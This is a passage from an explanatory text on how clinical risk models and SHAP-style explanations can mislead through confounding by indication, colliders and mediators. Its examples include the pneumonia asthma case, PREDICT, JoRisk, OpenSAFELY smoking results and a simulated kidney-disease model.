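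This explanation is plausible, but little published evidence supports it. The papers from the 1990s list asthma as a feature without printing the rule, and Caruana and colleagues don't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. Selection may also have contributed. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill than the others. Admission would then be a collider, like the glucose reading in the breakfast example. Under either explanation, sending a patient home because she has asthma would be a mistake.

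### Risk under current care

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, use the term risk "under current care" for what such a model estimates. It is the risk expected if patients go on being treated as those in the model's data were. For a patient with features x, it is an average over the possible treatments t:

risk under current care = Σ P(death | x, t) × P(t | x)

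The first factor is the death rate of these patients under treatment t, and the second is the share who received it. The model doesn't need treatment data, because the outcomes already reflect this average.

An accurate prediction can lead to an unsafe decision. Suppose a young woman with asthma has pneumonia, and the model would put her risk of death at 1.2% without the asthma. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, found that asthma lowered the odds of death by about 20%. That reduction brings her predicted risk to 0.96%, below the 1% limit, so she becomes a candidate for home treatment.

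Now suppose that 90% of patients like her went to intensive care, where 0.7% died, and 10% received ordinary hospital care, where 3.3% died. Her risk under current care is

0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 3.3% = 0.96%

The prediction is correct, and it will also pass a test on held-out records, because doctors treated those patients in the same way. But sending patients like her home would reduce the share who receive intensive care from 90% to zero. If the difference between the two death rates is due to the care, her risk would rise to at least 3.3%. The true risk under home treatment isn't in the data, because every patient was in the hospital, and more records of the same kind wouldn't provide it.

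Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, because this would have left some severely ill people at home. They proposed instead to randomize which clinicians would see the model's predictions.

The assumption may hold for most low-risk patients. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also used data on 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which clinicians received a mortality model's output. The hospitals used fewer resources, and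 the patients did no worse. But a good average result can hide harm to a small group. Clinicians who see a low predicted risk can also still decide to admit a patient with asthma.

The 2005 study used a second data set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home, but this solved only part of the problem. At one threshold, the team's best model recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and only five (1.3%) had died or suffered another severe outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had been in the hospital, and the team had to assume that they would have done equally well at home. The team's estimate that the model could save about $1.5 billion a year depended on that assumption.

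Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a high predicted risk under current care is no better a guide to treatment, because the model doesn't estimate the patient's risk under more aggressive treatment. The same problem affects QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk, because some people in its data started taking statins during follow-up. If doctors change their treatment in response to a model, they also change the conditions under which its predictions were accurate.

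### What the readable model made possible

The Pittsburgh team decided against using neural networks in its planned clinical trial, even though they were the most accurate models. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could remove it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a neural network might have recommended sending them home, and nobody would have noticed the reason.

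The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but that error was in a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

It is unclear how much accuracy was lost by choosing logistic regression over the neural network. Accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Caruana and colleagues cite 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on the smaller data set. But in the 2005 study, logistic regression had reached 0.83 with half as many training patients, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables caused the drop to 0.77. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the neural network's advantage was only about 0.02.

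By 2015, Caruana and colleagues could avoid most of this cost. They used a generalized additive model with a few interactions between pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each function fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, and it was slightly more accurate than the less readable models tested.

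| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The asthma pattern appeared again, as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Lengerich and colleagues later estimated that the odds of death were 18% lower for patients with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain.

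The three patterns are a strong argument for explanations because all of them improved the predictions, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed them. In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. Doctors needed only to recognize that the direction of the asthma graph was wrong to spot a problem with the model, but the graph contained no advice about treating asthma.

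### What an expert can miss, and what editing can't repair

According to Caruana and colleagues, the original team missed the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain, even though its models were readable and it was looking for patterns of this kind. The team may have noticed the asthma problem because the program produced a short, explicit rule about it.

An expert will also have trouble spotting an error that points in the expected direction. Suppose heart failure would triple the odds of dying from pneumonia for patients treated at home, but good hospital care reduces the increase to 30%. The graph for heart failure would still show a higher risk, as any doctor would expect, but its shape would not reveal that treatment had removed most of the danger. Some patients with heart failure might then wrongly fall below the risk limit for home care.

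A more basic problem is that editing alone can't show what a patient's risk would be at home. A 20% reduction in the odds corresponds to an asthma term of about −0.22 on the log-odds scale. Deleting the term sets it to zero and raises the young woman's predicted risk from 0.96% back to 1.2%. This is an improvement, because her predicted risk is no longer below the limit. But 1.2% is the risk of a similar patient without asthma who is treated in hospital, and her risk at home could be 3.3% or higher. An expert could redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but would have to guess by how much or find data on patients treated at home.

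Removing the asthma term leaves some information about asthma in the model, because the model also includes the number of diseases a patient has, and the 1997 list of features names asthma as one of the ten conditions that count toward it. If the developers drop the feature and retrain, correlated features such as wheezing can partly replace it. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features would change the graphs of the others, and that people are tempted to read their models causally because the models are easy to understand.

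### Features that record what clinicians did

In the asthma case, a diagnosis stood in for the treatment, but other features record clinicians' actions directly. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of 30-day hospital readmission, using 195,901 patients. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six terms that added most to that prediction were all drugs, including several chemotherapy drugs and ondansetron, which treats nausea. The drugs were a sign that the patient had a cancer that might not be responding well to treatment. This is confounding by indication, and withholding the ondansetron would have made the patient feel worse with no benefit.

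A laboratory test contains similar information even before the result comes back, because somebody had a reason to order it. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common types of laboratory test in the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For each test, they compared how well its result and its timing (the time of day, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered it) predicted three-year survival.

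For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. Agniel and colleagues could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). A blood test in the middle of the night often means that a doctor or nurse was worried about the patient, perhaps because of something the record doesn't contain, such as how the patient looked.

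Sicker patients also have more tests. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients whom anesthesiologists had rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A model could therefore learn a good deal about a patient's health from the number of tests.

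The pneumonia model also predicted lower risk when the value for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was zero. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. But according to the 1997 paper, the database used zero for both missing and normal values, so the lower risk may partly reflect normal kidneys. Readers can't distinguish between these two explanations from the graph alone.

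Some developers now try to measure how much a model relies on such patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses up to 39 laboratory measurements. Doctors often order tests because they already suspect a problem, so the developers ran control analyses to estimate how much the pattern of testing contributed to the model's predictions.

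### Risk curves that jump at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. Lengerich and colleagues looked for signs of this habit in the curves of additive models. The underlying risk from failing kidneys presumably rises smoothly as blood urea nitrogen increases. If doctors begin treatment at 40 and it works, the observed risk will stop rising or drop there. The curve then reflects both the biology of the disease and the hospital's treatment policy.

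They simulated this process with different treatment benefits and with doctors who followed a threshold either strictly or loosely. Strict thresholds produced sudden jumps in the risk curve, while loose ones produced humps, where risk rose and then fell as more patients received treatment. Both shapes appeared in the old pneumonia data. Risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, and it rose steeply between blood urea nitrogen values of 30 and 40 before leveling off. Patients with a serum creatinine above 5, a sign of advanced kidney disease, were more likely to survive than expected from the model's other features.

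A doctor who used that last curve to guide treatment would try to keep creatinine high. Lengerich and colleagues warn that an automated system could make the same mistake or give these patients lower priority for care.

Lengerich and colleagues then examined three data sets from the intensive care units of one hospital system, spanning about three decades. The steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen had shrunk over that time, and so had the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60, though a jump at 80 remained. They attribute these changes to better care. Other irregularities persisted, including a fall in the risk of death once blood sodium rose above 150. In all three data sets, patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range.

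For the most recent data, they could also check which treatments patients had received. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium levels above 150. The risk associated with creatinine peaked at moderately high values and fell sharply at very high ones, where doctors used more continuous dialysis. These patterns support the idea that treatment changes the shape of the risk curves. No comparable check had been possible with the pneumonia data.

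Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine might also benefit from the care that the sickest patients receive. It is reasonable to use an explanation this way, to identify where hospitals should examine their practice, but the curve alone doesn't show that earlier dialysis would help. Some patients with very high creatinine may be otherwise stable after years of kidney failure, while a moderate value in another patient may be the first sign that several organs are failing.

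## Blood-pressure drugs, statins and smoking: risk models that seem to point the wrong way

In the pneumonia data, good treatment probably made asthma look safe. A useful drug can also look dangerous, because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at high risk.

PREDICT is a set of equations that estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One input is whether the person takes blood-pressure medication. In a preprint, van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk was 11% with the medication field set to "yes" and 8% with "no". In the published article, the woman is instead 75 years old with a more typical cholesterol ratio, and the figures are 15% and 11%.

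In both versions, her risk appears to fall by about a quarter if she stops taking her tablets. Nobody should give her that advice. A likely explanation for the difference is that PREDICT has no input for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure). Such a diagnosis leads doctors to prescribe the medication, and it also raises the risk of cardiovascular disease:

medication ← earlier hypertension → cardiovascular disease

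The blood-pressure field creates a second problem. The medication works mainly by lowering blood pressure, so blood pressure is a mediator. Changing the medication field to "no" while leaving the pressure at 120 describes a different woman, whose pressure is 120 without drugs and who probably has healthier arteries. If the real woman stopped her tablets, her pressure would probably rise, and the second prediction would not apply to her.

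Despite both problems, 15% may be an accurate estimate for women like her who take the medication, and without the medication field the equations would probably underestimate their risk. But it is a mistake to treat the gap between 15% and 11% as the effect of the drug.

### Confounding by indication in numbers

The infection example showed that a helpful drug can look harmful when doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with severe disease. Another invented example shows what can happen if a hospital then acts as if the drug were harmful, or if its records capture severity only partly. A drug cuts heart attack risk by a quarter, from 20% to 15% among 1,000 patients with severe disease and from 4% to 3% among 1,000 with mild disease. Doctors prescribe it to 80% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

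| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 120 of 800 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Mild disease | 3 of 100 (3%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| All | 123 of 900 (13.7%) | 76 of 1,100 (6.9%) |

The drug helps both groups, but a model without severity as a feature would predict a risk of 13.7% for treated patients and 6.9% for untreated ones. The predicted risk is higher for treated patients because 89% of them have severe disease, compared with 18% of untreated patients.

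Taking all 900 patients off the drug would lead to 41 more heart attacks, 40 of them among the severe patients. A hospital that read the bottom row as the drug's effect would expect about 61 fewer, with the patients' risk falling from 13.7% to 6.9%.

Real models usually contain some information about severity, such as age or a blood-pressure reading, but partial information may not be enough. Suppose the records classify disease as severe or mild, and the classification is right for 80% of patients in each group, regardless of treatment. A model that includes it would learn these risks:

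| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as severe | 14.6% | 11.5% |
| Recorded as mild | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The drug still looks harmful in both rows. Most of the patients who were recorded as mild and received the drug were severe cases that the records misclassified. Doctors could see how ill these patients were, but the model's data doesn't include that information.

Van Geloven and colleagues explain why a model fitted only to untreated patients still fails to predict patients' risk without the drug. If PREDICT's developers had fitted their model this way, its prediction for the 75-year-old woman would again have been around 11%, because it would have been based on people whom doctors had seen no need to treat. In the invented example, a model fitted to the untreated patients without severity as an input would predict 6.9% for everyone, although a severe patient's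 risk without the drug is 20%.

Restricting the data in this way is common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. A model built from such data has no information on how patients fare without the machine. It may also predict poorly how new candidates would fare on the machine, if doctors selected the earlier patients for reasons missing from the records.

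### JoRisk and the statin at the top of the chart

The top-ranked feature in JoRisk, a Jordanian model of cardiovascular risk, is a drug. Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026) present the model in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*. They started with the national health records of about 600,000 people, but many lacked basic measurements, and they built the final model on 4,672 patients, half of whom developed cardiovascular disease between 2018 and 2022. JoRisk reached an AUC of 0.844 on held-out patients, compared with 0.776 for a model that used only age, sex and blood pressure.

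The most influential feature was whether a patient received lipid-lowering drugs, most of which were statins. Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but for the patient Moshawih and colleagues use as an example, lipid-lowering treatment had the longest bar, and it pointed toward higher risk.

| Feature of the example patient | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Lipid-lowering drug | +0.49 |
| Variation in systolic blood pressure | +0.37 |
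| Older age | +0.37 |
| No blood-pressure drug | −0.13 |
| Female sex | −0.12 |

The contributions start from an average of −0.04 and end at 0.943, which Moshawih and colleagues call the "final estimated risk". But a probability can't be negative, so −0.04 must be on another scale, probably the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which explanation software commonly uses for this type of model. A log odds of −0.04 corresponds to a probability of 49%, which fits a data set where half the patients are cases.

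On this scale, 0.943 means a probability of about 72%, not 94%, although JoRisk later calibrates its probabilities, which could change the figure somewhat. The statin's +0.49 likewise multiplies the odds by about 1.6 rather than adding 49 percentage points to the probability.

Even 72% would be too high for a typical clinic, because the developers chose equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. In their data set with a natural mix of patients, only about 5% developed it. At that rate, a 72% risk in the balanced data becomes roughly 12%, if the selection didn't otherwise change the patterns. A doctor who took the chart literally could therefore be wrong about both the size of the risk and the reason for it.

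Moshawih and colleagues write that statin use may reflect high cholesterol or a higher risk to begin with, which is confounding by indication, and they don't claim that statins cause heart disease. They included drugs partly as substitutes for diagnoses, because doctors in Jordan record diagnostic codes inconsistently, while the health ministry dispenses long-term drugs only for a documented condition. A "yes" in the statin field therefore indicates that the patient probably has a lipid disorder.

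That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In the full national data, 49.6% of patients with cardiovascular disease received lipid-lowering drugs, compared with 47.3% of the others. The gap was wider for blood-pressure drugs (56.9% versus 48.3%), yet these had much less influence on JoRisk. The high rank of lipid-lowering drugs may therefore depend on the other features or on how the developers selected the 4,672 patients.

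Part of the statin's importance may also be reverse causation, because doctors routinely prescribe a statin after a heart attack. Moshawih and colleagues excluded people with earlier cardiovascular disease and write that their design ensured exposures came before outcomes. But they also set a minimum number of tablets dispensed "over the study period", which suggests that they counted prescriptions throughout the five years, including any written after a heart attack.

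Their account of blood-pressure drugs is contradictory. In the example, *not* taking one lowered the patient's predicted risk by 0.13, which would normally mean that taking one raises it. But they write that taking the drugs had a protective effect across the whole group. Both could be true if the feature affects predicted risk differently in different patients, but they don't propose this. They also say the example agrees with evidence that people with untreated hypertension have more cardiovascular events, although that evidence suggests the opposite.

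Developers often check an explanation by asking whether it fits medical knowledge. Moshawih and colleagues, for example, conclude that SHAP confirmed the model's agreement with established disease mechanisms. But blood-pressure drugs would pass this check whether SHAP showed them raising or lowering predicted risk, because taking them is a sign of high risk and they also reduce that risk.

In their discussion, Moshawih and colleagues suggest using the predicted risk to guide decisions about lifestyle changes, lipid-lowering therapy and stronger blood-pressure treatment, though they don't advise anyone to stop or start a drug because of its rank. But if a doctor prescribes a statin because a patient's predicted risk is high, and then runs JoRisk again at the next visit, the predicted risk will probably be higher than before, even if the drug is working, because the statin field now contains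 a "yes". JoRisk can't compare what would happen to the patient with and without a statin, and it wasn't designed to.

### Smoking and death from Covid-19

Confounding by indication arises when a model lacks a feature needed to interpret it causally. A model can also mislead by including too many features, as happened with smoking early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, analyzed the primary care records of 17,278,392 adults in England, of whom 10,926 died of Covid-19 by early May 2020. They reported hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups. A ratio above 1 means the first group's rate is higher. Current smokers had a higher death rate than people who had never smoked when the researchers adjusted only for age and sex, but a lower rate when they adjusted for all the factors in the study. They then fitted further models to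 find out why.

| Factors in the model besides smoking | Hazard ratio for current smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98–1.18 |
| Age, sex, chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90–1.06 |
| All factors | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |

Chronic respiratory disease accounted for much of the change. Lung disease is a mediator here, as birthweight was between smoking and infant death, so the fully adjusted ratio leaves out the harm smoking does by causing lung disease.

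This can explain why the ratio falls toward 1, but it doesn't easily explain a ratio below 1. If a habit does harm only by causing lung disease, holding lung disease constant should make the habit look neutral. Van Geloven and colleagues point to a second mechanism, in which lung disease is also a collider. Some people develop it because they smoke, and others because of an inherited weakness that may itself make Covid-19 more dangerous:

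smoking → lung disease ← inherited weakness → death

An invented example with 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers combines the two mechanisms. In each group, 100 people have an inherited weakness that always leads to lung disease and carries a 10% risk of death from the infection. Smoking gives lung disease to another 200 smokers, whose risk of death is 2%. Everyone else has a risk of 1%.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
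|---|---|---|
| With lung disease | 14 of 300 die (4.7%) | 10 of 100 die (10%) |
| Without lung disease | 7 of 700 die (1%) | 9 of 900 die (1%) |
| All | 21 of 1,000 die (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 die (1.9%) |

Smoking kills two extra people per 1,000, as the bottom row shows. But among people without lung disease, smokers and non-smokers die at the same rate, and among people with lung disease, smokers die at a much lower rate. As with the low-birthweight babies of smokers, this is because the smokers' lung disease usually has a less dangerous cause. In a model that adjusts for lung disease, smoking would therefore appear to protect people.

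Nobody has shown how much this second mechanism contributed to the English result. Another possibility is that smokers often quit when they become seriously ill, leaving a healthier group of current smokers. That would fit the fully adjusted ratio of 1.19 for former smokers. The cohort study *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19* addressed this by using people's smoking status from five years earlier. People who smoked then were more likely to die of Covid-19 but less likely to be admitted to hospital or intensive care.

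A Dutch study, *Risk of death due to COVID-19 among current and former smokers*, found that the risk of death was 30% higher in former smokers and 8% higher in current smokers, though the 8% increase was not statistically significant. That increase is close to the English ratio of 1.07. Together, these results suggest that current smoking slightly raises the risk of dying from Covid-19, but they don't rule out that it has no effect.

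Williamson and colleagues cautioned readers against interpreting their estimates as causal effects and used smoking as their example. They also wrote that the results did not support a protective effect of nicotine, an idea then under discussion because several hospitals had reported few smokers among their Covid-19 patients. They called for a separate study designed to measure the effect of smoking.

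### The Table 2 fallacy

In many medical papers, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists the results for every variable in a regression model. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013 for the mistake of reading every coefficient in that second table as an effect.

It is a mistake because each variable needs its own set of adjustments. To estimate the total effect of a cause, researchers should adjust for the confounders between it and the outcome but not for its mediators. A variable can be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another. In the Covid-19 study, smoking and lung disease would plausibly have these roles:

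| Effect on Covid-19 death of | Smoking | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | Confounder, so adjust for it | The cause under study |
| Smoking | The cause under study | Mediator, so leave it out |
| Deprivation | Mediator, so leave it out | Mediator, so leave it out |

A model that includes both smoking and lung disease could be suitable for the first row if it also included the other confounders, but it would be wrong for the other two rows. No single model gives the total effect in all three rows, although the software prints a number for each variable in the same format.

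Adjusting for different kinds of variables can produce the same hazard ratio. In the English study, the fully adjusted ratio for hypertension was also 0.89, compared with 1.09 when adjusted only for age and sex. Williamson and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to adjusting for diabetes and obesity. Obesity can raise blood pressure and make Covid-19 more dangerous, so it is plausibly a confounder, and adjusting for it may be correct. Lung disease, by contrast, was a mediator of smoking's effect. The ratio for hypertension also varied widely by age, from 3.10 in people under 40 to 0.73 in those over 80. Williamson and colleagues could not explain the low figure in older people and suggested examining their frailty and medication.

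In *Table 2 Fallacy*, a talk to statisticians, Tennant (2020) extends the argument from regression to prediction models in general. One of his examples is a report that bald men had a higher risk of severe Covid-19. The importance of baldness depends on whether the model also includes age and sex, because older men are more likely to be bald and more likely to die of the disease. Tennant concludes that developers of data-driven models shouldn't rank features by importance at all.

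That conclusion seems too strong, because explanations can also help experts find a model's mistakes, as in the pneumonia project.

### What French officials did with the results

The English study also became part of a French dispute about which workers needed protection from the virus. Van Geloven and colleagues write that policymakers initially took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and that France therefore nearly excluded smokers from its shielding policies. French documents from 2020 confirm that officials relied on the study, but they don't support the claims about smoking.

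In May 2020, the French government defined 11 situations in which vulnerable employees could stay off work with state-supported pay. The list matched one that the country's public health council, the Haut Conseil de la santé publique (HCSP), had drawn up in April. It included chronic lung disease, obesity and diabetes but not smoking, so smokers as a group had no protection to lose.

In August, the government cut the list to four criteria (Ministère du Travail, *Décret no 2020-1098 du 29 août 2020*, 2020). The remaining criteria were cancer under treatment, a weakened immune system, severe kidney disease, and diabetes in people aged 65 or over who also had obesity or damaged blood vessels. The list no longer included chronic lung disease, so a smoker with damaged lungs could lose protection, but the hazard ratio for smoking was not the reason.

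An obesity association and several individuals challenged the decree before France's highest administrative court. According to the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 15 octobre 2020* (2020), the health ministry defended the shorter list with a chart of risk factors from an English study published in *Nature* on 8 July 2020. The court didn't name the study, but the journal and date match OpenSAFELY. The judge found that the chart did not explain all of the government's choices, in particular why diabetes or obesity should count only in combination and only in people aged 65 or over. The order, which doesn't mention smoking, suspended the new criteria, and the court's press release, *Suspension des nouveaux critères de vulnérabilité au covid-19* (2020), confirmed that the May list applied again.

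The HCSP's *Avis relatif à l'actualisation de la liste des facteurs de risque* (2020), which appeared two weeks later, comes closest to the reported mistake. The council copied the fully adjusted hazard ratios from the English study and presented them as independent risk factors for death. In its summary of the study, it included former smoking, with a hazard ratio of 1.19, but omitted current smoking. It also listed hypertension (0.89) among the conditions not linked to a higher risk, and did not give the figures by age.

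But the council did not call smoking protective, and the same document cites American and British sources that list it as a risk factor. In May, the HCSP's *Avis relatif au lien entre le tabagisme et la Covid-19* (2020) had cited an analysis of 13 Chinese studies in which smokers had about 2.5 times the odds of severe disease or death. In November, the government issued another decree, which broadly restored the May criteria, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Covid-19, la donne change pour les arrêts de travail*.

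A government choosing whom to shield needs to know each person's total risk, not whether smoking causes deaths from Covid-19. A single adjusted ratio provides neither. In the English study, the fully adjusted hazard ratio was 0.89 for current smoking and 1.63 for chronic respiratory disease. A smoker with chronic respiratory disease would therefore have about 1.45 times (0.89 × 1.63) the hazard of an otherwise identical person who had never smoked and had no such disease. Leaving smokers unprotected because of the 0.89 ratio would ignore the lung disease that many of them have because they smoke.

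## A simulated kidney-disease model whose true causes are known

Nobody knows the true effect of a feature in real records like those behind PREDICT and JoRisk, so researchers cannot check an importance score against it. In a simulation, they choose the effects themselves. Carriero and colleagues specified the causes of kidney disease in a simulated population and generated patients from those causes. They trained a prediction model in the usual way and compared its SHAP ranking with the causes they had chosen.

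### The simulated patients

In this population, hypertension, age and diabetes directly cause kidney disease. Smoking causes it indirectly, by raising blood pressure. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely:

smoking → hypertension → kidney disease

age → hospital stay ← kidney disease (with a further arrow from age to kidney disease)

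insulin ← diabetes → kidney disease

The model's task was to diagnose kidney disease in hospital patients from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. Its data left out diabetes status and anyone outside the hospital, two gaps that are common in practice.

Carriero and colleagues used XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to train the model on 20,000 simulated patients, then tested it on another 100,000. It reached an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched how often patients had the disease. Although the model was good by these usual standards, its SHAP values poorly reflected the causes of the disease.

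| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important, raises predicted risk |
| Hypertension | Raises risk | Much more important than smoking |
| Age | Raises risk | Higher age lowers predicted risk |
| Smoking | Raises risk through hypertension | Least important |

### What a doctor would get wrong

Smoking ranks last because hypertension mediates its effect on the kidneys, so smoking adds little to the prediction once the model includes blood pressure. A doctor who worked down the list might treat a patient's blood pressure without helping the patient quit smoking. In the simulation, perfect blood-pressure control would remove all the harm that smoking does to the kidneys, but smoking would still damage a real patient's lungs and arteries.

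Age has the wrong sign because a hospital stay is a collider, and the data included only people in the hospital. An invented example shows how this can reverse a real effect. Suppose kidney disease is twice as common in older people as in younger people, and half of the people who have it are in the hospital, whatever their age. Among people without it, 20% of the older ones and 4% of the younger ones are in the hospital for other reasons.

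| | Older people | Younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| In hospital with kidney disease | 50 | 25 |
| In hospital without kidney disease | 180 | 38 |
| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 50 of 230 (22%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

Younger people are rarely in the hospital without a serious reason, so kidney disease is more common among younger hospital patients than older ones. A hospital doctor could reasonably use this pattern to decide whom to test. A family doctor who did the same would test younger patients first and miss the disease in older ones. Nobody can change a patient's age, but body weight could be in the same place in the diagram, and a doctor who followed the chart would then advise patients to gain weight.

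Insulin ranks first because of confounding by indication. An insulin prescription shows that the patient has diabetes, which isn't one of the model's inputs. As with the 58-year-old woman, stopping the insulin would probably do harm.

### Why accuracy and calibration gave no warning

As in the pneumonia project, the test patients resembled the training patients. They were also all in the hospital, and insulin was again the only sign of their diabetes, so the misleading patterns improved the predictions.

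Having a doctor check for features that point in an implausible direction, like asthma in the pneumonia models, would have worked badly here. The doctor would probably have objected to the age pattern, which Carriero and colleagues consider worth keeping if the model will be used in similar hospitals. The model can use that pattern safely because, unlike the pneumonia model, it only diagnoses hospital patients and doesn't help decide whom to send home. The doctor would probably have accepted the insulin pattern, since patients who take insulin do have more kidney disease, but acting on it would be the most dangerous mistake of the three.

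Each error also needs a different repair. If the developers had recorded diabetes, insulin would probably have lost its importance. Adding people from outside the hospital would have corrected the sign for age. Removing hypertension would have made smoking look important again, but the chart would then have left out a treatable cause. The developers would need to know the causal diagram to choose among these repairs. Carriero and colleagues could explain every surprising result because they had drawn the diagram themselves. They note that such explanations become far harder with hundreds of features and an incomplete understanding of the disease.

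They built the simulation to contain these problems, so it doesn't show how often real models have them.

### When a predictive score does match an effect

SHAP's documentation includes a similar warning in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP, wrote with Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. The article simulates subscription renewals at a company. SHAP shows that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, because people who need the product use it heavily and report what goes wrong. But adding bugs would make customers slightly less likely to renew.

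Advertising has no effect on renewal in the simulation, but it ranks among the top three features because the company spends more on advertising to active users and to customers with a recent upgrade. Mistaking it for a cause of renewal is a less obvious error because the ranking looks plausible, and the company might discover the mistake only after raising its advertising budget.

SHAP did match the true effect of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other features and to anything unmeasured. Dillon and colleagues write that such independence is uncommon unless the data include an experiment. A drug would meet this condition if doctors assigned it at random instead of prescribing it to the patients who need it.

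Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out formal conditions for a simpler score. It measures how much the predicted probability changes, on average, when someone switches one input from 0 to 1 and leaves the others alone:

E[ P(Y=1 | Xᵢ=1, other features) − P(Y=1 | Xᵢ=0, other features) ]

They proved that this score is nonzero for every direct cause of the outcome and zero for all other features if four conditions hold. The data must include all relevant variables, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. The model must reproduce the true probabilities, and the correlations in the data must match the causal diagram, with no effects that happen to cancel out.

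The kidney model does not meet the first condition because it leaves out diabetes. But even a model that met all four conditions would give smoking a score of zero, since smoking acts only through hypertension. A doctor deciding whether to help a patient quit needs to know smoking's total effect, and the score identifies only direct causes.

When a cause is missing from the data, Cheng and colleagues accept a feature it influences as a substitute. Insulin's high score would then count as a correct detection of diabetes. That standard makes sense for judging whether a model relies on medically relevant information, but it doesn't help decide whether to stop the insulin.

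### Adding a causal diagram to the score

Some researchers have tried to correct Shapley values by building causal knowledge into them. Ordinary SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. Smoking is then added before hypertension and gets credit for the high blood pressure it causes.

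Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the analyst sets the features in S to the patient's values, lets the other features change according to the causal diagram, and averages the model's predictions.

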